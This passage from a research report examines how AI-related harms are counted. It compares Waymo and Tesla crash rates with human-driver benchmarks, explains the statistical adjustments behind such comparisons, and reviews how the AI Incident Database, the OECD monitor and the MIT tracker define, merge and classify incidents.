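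Waymo mostly combines all its driverless miles, arguing that splitting them leaves too few crashes for a reliable comparison and that safety researchers routinely combine data from different versions of a technology. That's reasonable for measuring its record to date, but it can hide a recent problem. Suppose a fleet has 150 injury crashes in its first 250 million miles and 36 in the next 20 million, after a faulty software update. The rate has tripled from 0.6 to 1.8 per million miles, but the combined rate rises only to 0.69.

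The interval is too narrow when crashes are linked. For example, one bad map update might send several cars into the same barrier in a week. If the 64 crashes in the whole IIHS sample had come in 32 linked pairs, the interval for the count would be 44 to 90 instead of 49 to 82.

The interval also does not account for mistakes in the count itself. The interval of 29 to 56 robot deaths does not allow for deaths that Layne's keywords missed, and NIOSH's older count of 61 lies outside it. More data narrows the interval but does not remove this kind of error, so even a very large study can produce a precise estimate that is wrong.

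### What a fair comparison needs

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) recommend how to compare automated vehicles with human drivers in *RAVE checklist*. The group included researchers from IIHS, Waymo and universities, so critics and companies at least have a shared list to refer to when they disagree.

The rates for automated vehicles and human drivers should cover the same kinds of road. According to NHTSA, the US death rate per mile in 2013 was 6.6 times as high on rural local roads as on urban interstates. Even a citywide average for human drivers can mislead if the robotaxis drive mostly downtown.

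The human and robotaxi rates also have to count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both vehicles' miles are in the denominator. When a robotaxi collides with a human driver, the fleet's record has one crashed vehicle and only the robotaxi's miles. The human benchmark should therefore be crashed vehicles per mile. According to figures Waymo quotes, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the crash rate as the benchmark would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

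Matching severity is more difficult, because a rule that looks objective, such as counting only crashes in which a vehicle was towed, can work differently for robotaxis. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in NHTSA's records in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Jang explains that companies have a car towed whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A deployed air bag is a better marker of severity, because it depends mainly on the force of the impact.

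Human drivers fail to report many crashes. Researchers can raise the human count to allow for that, or remove the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported. Raising the count assumes that the unreported human crashes are about as minor as those robotaxi crashes, which they may not be. Removing crashes requires researchers to judge each case.

Results are easier to read as crashes per mile than as miles per crash. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when the starting point is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when the starting point is 750,000.

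### One comparison, raw and adjusted

The IIHS study is the best independent comparison so far, and it includes enough detail to calculate the result both ways. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. IIHS took robotaxi crashes from companies' reports to NHTSA, robotaxi miles from Waymo, human crashes from state police records, and human miles from the Federal Highway Administration. It excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

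Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't on a public road, weren't crashes or happened under manual driving, along with two that had incomplete narratives. That left 736, of which 372 involved a driverless Waymo.

The three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" for 25 of the 372 crashes and "maybe" for 39. They counted both groups to avoid making Waymo look safer than it was.

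Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Ratio to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 1.83 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Waymo's cars crash 83 percent more often than human drivers on the raw count, but 68 percent less often after the adjustment. Both calculations use the same cars, miles and human drivers, and differ only in which dents count as crashes.

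The published interval for the adjusted ratio is 0.25 to 0.40. It accounts for chance but not for the researchers' judgment. That judgment matters much more here, because dropping the "maybe" cases lowers the ratio to well below 0.25.

Waymo's advantage would disappear if Teoh and colleagues had misjudged 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected, or 45 percent. Adding those crashes would bring Waymo's total to about 203, the number expected over 50 million miles at the human rate.

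Mentions of police involvement in the companies' reports provide a partial check. Across all companies, they appear for 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of those judged not reportable. The last group is so large that its 16 percent is about 92 crashes. All three groups together include roughly 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted. The percentages therefore don't quite support their view that their method overstates the number that people would report. If the same percentages applied to driverless Waymos, counting crashes by police involvement would give about 83, for a ratio of 0.41. That is probably too high, because police may come to a robotaxi crash that they would ignore if a human had been driving.

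Raising the human count to allow for unreported crashes gives a less favorable answer. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of US crashes go unreported. Doubling the human rate and keeping all 372 Waymo crashes gives a ratio of 0.92, close to no difference. But this treats every robotaxi scrape as equal to an unreported human crash, and most of the 372 were very minor.

The total also hides differences between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco result rests on 25 crashes, and its confidence interval only just excludes a rate equal to the human one. Austin's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it rests on two crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove barely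 changes the overall ratio.

IIHS did this work independently, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash narratives. No other company published enough mileage to be included. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Reading every narrative took three people, and the number of crashes keeps growing.

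### Waymo's own injury figures

Waymo's figures are more recent and cover more than five times as many miles, including some in Atlanta. The company takes its crash data from its reports to NHTSA and compares it with data on human drivers' crashes on surface streets in the same areas. It compares only outcomes that are fairly easy to identify in both sets of data, such as injuries and deployed air bags.

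The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had over 271.3 million miles with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance. Both numbers are calculated from the crash reductions on Waymo's page. The intervals use the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected for humans | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
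| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance, so any serious doubt must be about the human benchmark. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32 percent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 696 and the reduction falls from 82 to 74 percent.

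Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in areas where its cars drive most, which are often dense and crash-prone. This step is sound in principle, but it contributes to Waymo's human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with the IIHS figure of 1.27 for the San Francisco area. The unreported crashes explain part of the gap, and IIHS also included Oakland and other surrounding places. Much of the 90 percent reduction shown for San Francisco depends on these choices.

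Waymo's injury crash rate is below the human rate even when compared with a much lower human benchmark. Across all cities, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including crashes with minor injuries that may not have been reported to police. That is 55 percent below the unadjusted IIHS human rate of 1.49, used here instead of Waymo's benchmark of 3.77. IIHS itself found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, a ratio of 0.19 with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32. That result excludes seven Waymo crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven had caused injuries, the ratio would be about 0.28.

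Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some crashes that the company reports to NHTSA, including those in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits somebody else. Police data don't list untouched vehicles either, so the same rule applies to human drivers. But if robotaxis provoke such crashes more often than human drivers do, for instance by stopping in odd places, the comparison would not show it.

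### Empty cars and crash types

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. A human-driven car always has somebody inside who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang measured the effect across automated vehicles from all companies. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28 percent caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. When only driverless crashes with somebody in the automated vehicle were counted, the figure was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash causes injury.

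Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its air bags fire whether or not anybody is inside. The air bag reduction is as large as the injury reduction, which is good evidence that empty cars aren't the main explanation. Having fewer injuries because fewer people are on board is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add traffic, but it is less relevant to passengers.

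Jang's main method compares the mix of crash types. It doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also relatively rare. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

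Such shares don't measure how often the cars crash, but they are consistent with the crash rates. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91 percent lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent lower, but the interval for that result includes zero difference. On Waymo's page, 88 of the 183 injury crashes are rear-end crashes. The rate of rear-end injury crashes is 48 percent below the human benchmark, and the rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96 percent below it.

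The company narratives are a weak point in these comparisons. Jang had a language model classify them and checked its answers against the separate fields that record where each vehicle was damaged. Those fields indicated that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. The companies' wording probably made their cars look more passive than they were. Jang used the damage fields for the rear-end result, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the narratives to decide which vehicle struck the other.

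Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because they come from claimants and insurers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, one study found that Waymo vehicles had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so modern safety equipment doesn't explain much of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. The study also counted liability claims, which depend partly on fault.

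Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in the places studied. They don't cover freeways or snow, and their results can't be applied to other companies' cars.

### What the miles can show about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes in the study is therefore almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly.

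This human rate is also a better benchmark for a robotaxi fleet than the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, because it comes from similar streets and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse than human drivers, about half the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated from the national rate.

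At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crash involvements in the 271.3 million miles Waymo has now driven. If Waymo had been in none or one, it would be reasonable evidence of a lower death rate, but two would fall just short of the usual 95 percent standard. The benchmark is rough because Waymo has since added areas and IIHS didn't adjust for where in each city the cars drive.

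Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because, it says, it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It counts deaths in its category of serious injury or worse, which has three crashes. That number could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm which crashes belong in the category and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even if it rose to five, it would be 91 percent below the 58 expected for human drivers. But a large drop in the combined category doesn't prove an equal drop in deaths, because the rare crashes that kill people may differ in kind from those that seriously injure them.

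A few cases also depend on whether the definition includes crashes that a vehicle was involved in but did not start. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August. A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Nothing in this sequence suggests that the Waymo started the crash. The human benchmark includes vehicles involved in this way, so a fair comparison has to include the Dallas death in Waymo's count. With so few deaths, leaving out one such case could change the conclusion.

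Waymo also cites its own simulations of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In them, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Kalra and Paddock left out this kind of prior evidence. It supports the idea that the cars will be less deadly, but a simulation of past human mistakes can't include mistakes that only software makes.

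### Tesla's comparison with the US average

Tesla has made claims of a similar size for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. In November 2025 it said that cars using the system had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, seven times fewer minor ones, and five times fewer collisions off the highway. A letter from Senator Markey's office to NHTSA lists other versions, including a chart shown by Elon Musk with 85 percent fewer crashes and a reported statement by Tesla's finance chief that the system is "10x safer" than a human-driven car.

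Tesla's main comparison doesn't match its own collisions well with those in the US average. Tesla counts a collision as major if an air bag or similar restraint fires. It built the US average from three federal data sets. The one it considers the closest match is a sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many damaged cars need a tow even though no air bag fired, so the US average probably includes less severe crashes.

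As a rough check, Waymo's benchmark puts the human rate of air bag deployments in a driver's own vehicle at 1.06 per million miles on city streets. Tesla's US average for major collisions is higher, at about 1.5 per million miles, even though it also includes freeways, which have fewer crashes. A national average based on air bag deployments would probably be well below 1.5, which would reduce Tesla's advantage.

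The cars differ as well. Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that, according to Tesla, the average US car in the comparison is more than 12 years old. Koopman calls the release "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

Tesla publishes figures for its own cars under manual control, which show how much of the advantage remains without Full Self-Driving. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the following numbers, where "active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

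| Drivers | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 660,000 | 1.52 |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million | 0.45 |

By Tesla's count, people driving Teslas themselves with active safety on have 70 percent fewer major collisions than the US average. Newer cars, different owners, different roads and the mismatched definitions could all contribute to the difference. If the rate with Full Self-Driving is a seventh of the US average, or about 0.22, it is still only about half the rate for the same kind of car with a human driving.

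Tesla has since offered a narrower comparison that addresses some of the criticism. Its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its requests for exemptions from vehicle rules, compares Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas that have active safety, and separates the results by type of road. It reports that major collision rates were 40 to 69 percent lower with Full Self-Driving, and minor collision rates 48 to 59 percent lower, based on nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. Because all the cars are Teslas, differences in their age matter much less and the collision definitions should match.

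This is better evidence than the sevenfold claim, but drivers choose when to switch the system on. They may drive themselves in heavy rain or on a confusing street, which would put more of the difficult miles in the manual group. Separating freeways from other roads removes only part of that difference. Outsiders also can't check the totals crash by crash, as they can with Waymo, which publishes a list linking each crash it counts to a federal report.

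Adjustments of this kind can remove most of an apparent advantage. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's quarterly crash rates, which seemed to show 43 percent fewer crashes with more automation. After the study controlled for where people drove, the difference fell to 10 percent.

Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show how safely a Tesla drives unsupervised, because an attentive human prevents some of the system's crashes. That would require data from Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis, whose mileage Electrek put at 380,000 in late July 2026. If nobody died in those miles, the death rate could still be as high as about 790 per 100 million miles by the rule of three, more than 600 times the US average.

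## What existing AI incident databases count

Workplaces and roads had official record keepers long before robots and automated cars arrived. Most other uses of AI, such as chatbots, hiring software and image generators, have no official record keeper, so public counts of AI harms come mainly from news reports. Three of the best-known projects that track these harms are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor began building in 2018; an automated monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly high-income countries; and a tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

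### How an event gets in

The AI Incident Database (AIID) invites anyone to submit published reports through a web form, even if they doubt that the event qualifies. Editors then decide whether it does. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to check that there was a specific event, that it involved an identifiable AI system, that the system helped cause it, that it led to harm or a credible near miss, and that at least one source supports the essentials.

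Editors judge causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This resembles the contribution test applied earlier to robots and cars. But the editors work mostly from news stories and legal filings, not vehicle logs, and they record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

All reports about one event, including later ones about a lawsuit or a recall, go into one record. If the same system fails again in the same way, editors can file the repeat as a "variant" of the earlier incident or give it its own record.

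The OECD monitor uses software at every step. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They label a summary of each event, then each of its articles, and the event receives the most common label among the articles. Another model compares each new incident with the ten most similar records to determine whether to merge them.

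The MIT tracker adds labels to the AIID's records and doesn't look for events itself. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how a language model reads the reports on an incident, summarizes the harm and assigns categories of risk. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of ten types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss. It uses only the structured summary for this step, because commentary in the news stories had led to wrong ratings.

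Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and a regulator opens an inquiry three weeks later. Atherton and McGregor use a similar case to explain merging. The AIID and the MIT tracker would each have one record. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The monitor would then count the incident twice unless the merging step caught the duplicate.

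### What each one calls an incident

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The OECD's definition requires actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, the OECD calls it a hazard. The MIT tracker includes whatever incidents the AIID's editors have accepted.

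In the AIID's Incident 8, self-driving cars that Uber was testing ran red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of near harm, meaning that the cars' behavior would have hurt someone in different circumstances. It is therefore an incident in the AIID and the MIT tracker, but only a hazard under the OECD's definition. Anyone comparing totals has to check whether the OECD figure includes hazards.

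Other researchers define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition and notes that no consensus on a definition had emerged by July 2025.

### The rise from 233 to 362

The most quoted count appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The report also charts the OECD monitor's incidents, which reached 435 in January 2026. The monitor's six-month average was 326 incidents a month, about eleven times the AIID's monthly average for 2025.

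Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend on news coverage. If journalists wrote twice as many stories about the same number of AI failures, both counts would probably rise.

The yearly totals also keep changing, according to both the Index and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 721 incidents in a download of the AIID from August 1, 2024. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 962 in a download from March 10, 2025, an increase of 241. If the Index's totals were spread evenly over each year, about 166 incidents would have happened between those dates. The other 75 or so additions were probably older events that editors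 had recently entered. The figure for 2025 is therefore likely to grow, and if the 233 already includes late additions, the true rise in recorded incidents is more than 55 percent.

At least five explanations fit the rise, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | How to test it | Do the databases have the data? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm for the same amount of use | Divide harm by use | No, they have no measure of use |
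| People use AI more | Compare the growth of incidents with the growth of use | No, for the same reason |
| The press pays more attention | Divide incidents by all news coverage of AI | Partly: Event Registry could supply the coverage |
| Editors and submitters do more work | Recount using only submitters who were active every year | Yes, for the AIID |
| The rules changed | Apply one set of rules to events from every year | Partly: rejected submissions would need checking too |

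A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and the AI Index provides some evidence about harm without relying on journalists. It asked business leaders whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents, as defined by the OECD, and 8 percent said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent. These organizations may have had more failures, perhaps because they used AI more, or they may have become better at noticing them. The survey also can't measure scams against individuals, such as the use of a cloned voice to rob a pensioner, and scams account for much of the AIID's growth.

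Press attention has almost certainly contributed to the rise in reported incidents, as Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, says in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). In the article's breakdown of MIT tracker data, reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, rose eightfold from 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. If editors had simply worked harder on every category, all of them should have risen. But journalists may have lost interest in biased algorithms once deepfakes became common, so the fall in discrimination reports isn't good evidence that discrimination declined.

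News coverage of AI risks also varies by country and by an outlet's political leaning. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that socioeconomic and environmental risks made up a much smaller share of AI risk coverage in Israeli and Indian outlets than in outlets from the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Australia. In the United States, right-leaning outlets emphasized malicious use, while left-leaning outlets emphasized socioeconomic and environmental risks. A database that added more right-leaning sources could therefore show a rise in malicious use even if malicious use had not become more common.

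The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* deals with part of this problem by measuring each theme's share of coverage. This removes growth that affects every theme equally, so the shares can show, for instance, that child safety is gaining attention relative to privacy. But because the shares add up to 100 percent, they can't show whether harm as a whole is rising.

The explanation about editors would be the easiest to test, because the AIID's data include submission details. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports, so one active new editor could noticeably raise the yearly count.

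Both databases have also changed their rules. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, December 2022) proposed the additional categories after a backlog of submissions that didn't qualify as incidents had built up. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024, and its monthly series has a break at that date until it finishes relabelling earlier records.

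The AIID's latest guide came out in October 2026, too late to explain the rise in 2025, although some of it describes what editors were already doing. It could affect the 2026 count. For example, editors may now keep one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a notable event within it, so one operation can produce two incidents.

### What counts as one incident

Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the AIID's editors, reviewed the more than 750 incidents in the database to find out which kinds were hardest to record. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many of their children ended up in foster care. The AIID records the whole scandal as a single incident, number 101, although each family could reasonably count as a separate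 case.

Other harms recur because millions of people use the same product. If a chatbot gives a thousand people the same dangerous answer, editors may see one news story or none. Some harms can't be observed in any one person. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors included it as a possible harm to society, although it is hard to name an individual it injured.

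One incident can therefore be an embarrassing chatbot reply or a scandal that brought down a government, so the number of records is a poor measure of the amount of harm.

Paeth and colleagues also argue that some facts will remain uncertain under any reporting rules. A company may not have kept the logs, a customer may have modified the system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. They recommend recording how confident the coder is in each fact. One of the AIID's classification schemes already does this by separating "known" causes from "potential" ones.

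### Injuries at work are hard to find

Ledford tested whether a policymaker could use the databases to learn how AI harms workers. The AIID had no field for harm to workers, so Ledford searched the text of its news reports for terms such as "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death" and read the results. Ledford found that only 57 of the 721 incidents, or 8 percent, involved harm to workers from AI in the workplace.

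The search terms differed greatly in accuracy. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, because the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. Layne had the same problem with robot deaths in the census, where the narratives were written for another purpose.

The OECD monitor does have a label for workers, and Ledford found 600 US incidents with it from January 2023 to August 2024. But the monitor's software applied the label to very different kinds of incidents. About 35 percent of the 600 were future threats, compared with 25 percent of the whole database. The incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where 70 percent were future threats and many concerned copyright or the use of a performer's likeness. The Hollywood strikes had received heavy coverage. The 600 incidents are therefore a poor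 guide to where AI hurts workers, since they would suggest that actors were in more danger than warehouse staff.

### How well human and model coders agree

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested whether language models could classify incidents as consistently as people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each rating. The MIT team compared eight models' classifications with those labels.

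For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the team used quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

In an invented example, one reviewer rates the severity of four incidents as 1, 2, 4 and 5, and another rates the same incidents 1, 3, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. To get the average expected by chance, we pair every rating from the first reviewer with every rating from the second, which gives 4. Kappa is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. It would be 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random ratings, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

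The two human reviewers' agreement on severity had a kappa of only 0.31, meaning their disagreements were about 69 percent as large as chance would have produced. Their kappa was higher, 0.56, for the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Kappa can be low even when reviewers often agree if nearly all the ratings are the same, which may have happened here because most incidents involve only a few of the ten types of harm. Still, a chart of average severity by year would depend on ratings that two careful reviewers often didn't agree on.

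Several models matched or exceeded the human score for severity, but four of the eight scored below zero on the AI Act's risk levels. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classification schemes.

This is encouraging, but the team improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it measured the result, so the model may do worse on new ones. The comparison also favors the models, because the human score compares one reviewer's labels with another's before any discussion, whereas the models' scores compare their labels with the reviewers' labels after discussion had removed some mistakes. A model could therefore beat the human score without being more accurate than either reviewer. The MIT AI Risk Repository plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

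An earlier check by Mylius suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, on the MIT AI Risk Repository's scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Ratings this rough are useful for sorting thousands of reports, but not for claiming that the average incident became slightly more serious.

### Why developers rarely add anything

News stories seldom explain why a system failed. The AIID's editors hoped to fill that gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found responses tagged on only 48 of 962 incidents. Most of these were reactions from victims, legislators or other outsiders, or remarks a spokesperson had made to a journalist. Only five reports were official statements a developer or deployer had volunteered.

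Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another company published a "field incident report" after its security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. The companies promised to learn from these events but didn't explain what they had learned. In many other cases, it isn't clear who should respond. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, often because a story about a scam names the platform where it spread but not the tool used to make the fake.

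McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own databases. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, concludes that after eight years this hasn't happened, and blames liability. A plaintiff suing for damages must show harm, and a company's frank account of how its product hurt someone would help the plaintiff do that. Governments face a related difficulty, since collecting such accounts could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

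McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. McGregor also says governments should start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because they already have ways of sharing data on software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. Starting there may be the most achievable plan, but it would leave out most of the harms in this report, such as a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian, because they don't involve an attack.

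McGregor also says that companies hold many user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes. Much of the missing information may therefore be in company files that outsiders can't see.

### Robots and vehicles as a test of coverage

For most AI harms, though not those from automated vehicles and robots, nobody can tell how much the incident databases miss, because there is no better list to check them against.

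Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crash incidents in one group of AIID records, those in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system and its users were harmed. Even if all 41 were among the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed in its Autopilot investigation, the group would include only about 4 percent of those crashes. A few more may be elsewhere in the AIID, such as crashes that hurt only a pedestrian.

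Deaths are more likely to make the news, but they don't always get separate records. A woman who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Indiana has her own record, Incident 319, but Incident 711 covers a federal inquiry that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Anyone counting records would count all those deaths as one incident, though they might find most of them by reading the attached reports.

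The gap is also large for self-driving cars. Companies reported 1,493 crashes of ADS vehicles to NHTSA from July 2021 to June 2025, more than the AIID's total for every kind of AI in March 2025. Atherton and McGregor say that a collision is ordinarily serious enough to count. Many of the 1,493 would fail the causation test because another driver hit the automated vehicle, but removing the most obvious cases still leaves about 530, which is more than half of the AIID's total. Since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more AIID incidents than automated vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined, so the database can include only a fraction of those crashes.

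No one seems to have published a count of robot deaths in any of the three databases. The nearest figure is from Ledford, whose search of the AIID for "worker death" matched 17 incidents, eight of them related to AI at work. Even if all eight were robot deaths, which is unlikely, they would equal only about a fifth of the 41 that Layne found in the United States alone. The search may have missed stories that used other words.

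But many robot deaths are missing because of how the databases define AI. The AIID's guide requires abilities such as perception, prediction or reasoning, and the OECD's definition requires a system that infers its outputs from the input it receives. An industrial arm that repeats programmed movements meets neither definition. The robot that crushed the die-cast operator in 1984 would probably not qualify. The driverless forklift that killed a warehouse worker in 2015 might, since it navigated by laser and detected an obstruction. Of the 41 deaths Layne counted, 34 involved fixed robots, so a complete AI database could properly leave out most of them, and the vehicle figures are a better test of completeness.

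News-based databases include some events that workplace and traffic records don't cover, such as the security robot's collision with the boy in the shopping center.

Vehicle crashes ought to be among the easiest AI harms to record, because they leave physical damage and many are already in NHTSA's public files. If most still don't reach the AIID, a low incident count in an area with no official records is very weak evidence that harm there is rare. For example, a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved, and so may never make a complaint that a journalist could find.

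The AIID's coverage probably differs so much between kinds of harm that a correction based on cars would be useless for hiring. Editors have little reason to enter thousands of minor crashes that NHTSA already lists, and a fake video of a famous actor is far more likely to make the news than a dented bumper or an unfair job rejection. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the AIID contains 4 percent of all AI harms and multiply its total by 25.

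## Designing AI incident reporting and estimating a harm rate

No single multiplier can correct today's AI incident counts, but regulators and companies could start collecting better records, using the history of robot and vehicle records as a guide to what to ask for. Each improvement has drawbacks, and the AI reporting laws passed so far include few of them.

### What to put in each record

The simplest change is to add a code for AI involvement to the forms that coroners, hospitals, police and census staff already fill in. Researchers could then find harms that no company or journalist hears about. Layne had to search for robot deaths by keyword because the death census had no code for robots.

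Staff would need training, and they could record only what they found out about each case. A coroner looking into a suicide may never see the person's conversations with a chatbot. The form should therefore offer "unknown" and "alleged" as well as "yes" and "no". Otherwise, a blank could mean either that AI played no part or that nobody checked. The count would also rise at first as staff got used to the code. Searching existing death narratives for keywords would take little work and would help show whether a code is worth adding.

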